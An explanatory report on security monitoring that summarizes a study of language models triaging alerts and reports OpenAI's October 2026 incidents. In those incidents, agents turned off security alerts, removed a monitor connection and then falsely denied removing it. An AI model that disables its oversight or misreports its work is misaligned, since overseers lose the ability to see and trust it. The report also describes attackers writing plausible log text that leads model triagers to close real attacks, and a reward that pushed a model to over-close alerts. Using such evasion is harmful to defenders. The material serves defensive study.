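In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested security monitors under a similar limit in a simulated company with 200 staff and about 415,000 log events a day. An attack counted as caught if analysts, reading alerts from the highest score down, would reach it before reading more than ten false alarms in a day. Without this limit, signatures caught 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Within the limit, they caught none, while a detector that combined weak signals about connected people, devices and programs caught 71%. When the company grew tenfold, another detector's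 rate fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack was mixed in with ten times as much ordinary activity.

### Language models that sort security alerts

A language model can read the alerts first and close those that look harmless, which saves limited reviews for the rest. Canale tested this with two of Google's models, giving each one an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and information about the people and machines involved. The table covers 39 attacks that the earlier detectors had caught.

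| Who closes alerts | False alarms per day | Attacks that still had an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32.7 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with limits | 7.3 | 28 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also hid 12 to 17 of the attacks from the analysts. The limits in the third row let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the detectors had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. With these limits, Flash-Lite hid six fewer attacks.

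Nobody had tried to influence the models in these runs. But attackers can write parts of a log, such as the name of a program or the reason given for a request. Canale first added fixed instructions on what the model should decide. These rarely worked, causing Flash-Lite to close one additional case and Gemini 4 to close no additional cases.

Another language model, acting as an adaptive attacker, did much better. It wrote text for the same kinds of fields, saw only the verdict, and tried again. Among the cases Flash-Lite had not already closed by itself, the attacker got 22% closed at the first attempt and 56% within eight, or 30% with the limits in place. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% of cases at the first attempt, and allowing up to four attempts did not raise that rate. With the limits, it succeeded in 8%.

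The successful texts were mimicry in the strict sense, because they described plausible routine work and gave the model no instructions. Canale had told the models to treat every field as untrusted data. This helps against an injected instruction but not against a false explanation, because a model can treat the explanation as data and still believe it. The model needs an independent record to check the explanation against, such as a list of approved maintenance work.

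Training can also push a model towards closing too many alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to an analyst earned 0 if it was a false alarm and 0.5 if it was an attack. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it on earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more reward whenever p is below 0.4, even though most security teams would want to see an alert with a 39% chance of being real. After this training, the model wrongly closed 43% to 86% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36%. Canale suspects the reward was the reason but couldn't confirm it.

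The best results came from restricting the language model's role. In Canale's final design, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model judged only the rest. The detectors caught 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of these depended on the model's judgment. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without hiding any of the 25. In a second set of simulations, it hid 4 of 23 such attacks.

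The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks in this design and failed each time. In two cases it got an alert closed, but the same attack had set off another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach. With only seven attempts, even a method that works a third of the time could fail every time.

The simulated company also faced about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of its size, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of a real analyst's work. The final design caught 88% of the types of attack its rules had been tuned on but only 17% of the others. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detectors found the red team only once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, so the language model would have had no alert to judge for most attacks in that setting.

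### Agents that disabled their monitors

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents weakened the company's monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other incident, discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's connection to the monitor so that the program would match a reference version, then told the user that it had not removed the connection.

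Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

In both incidents, the agents switched off part of the monitoring, so neither was a mimicry attack. MITRE's catalogue would class this as Defense Impairment. Better recognition of disguised actions wouldn't help once the monitor has stopped receiving data or its alerts no longer reach anyone. Defences against this include denying agents permission to change monitoring settings, or sending a regular test alert and checking that it arrives. Under auto mode's default rules, for example, its classifier should block attempts to disable logging.

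The false denial is a separate problem because it could mislead anyone who relied on the agent's account of its work. A user could find the missing connection without asking the agent, by comparing the program's code before and after the move.
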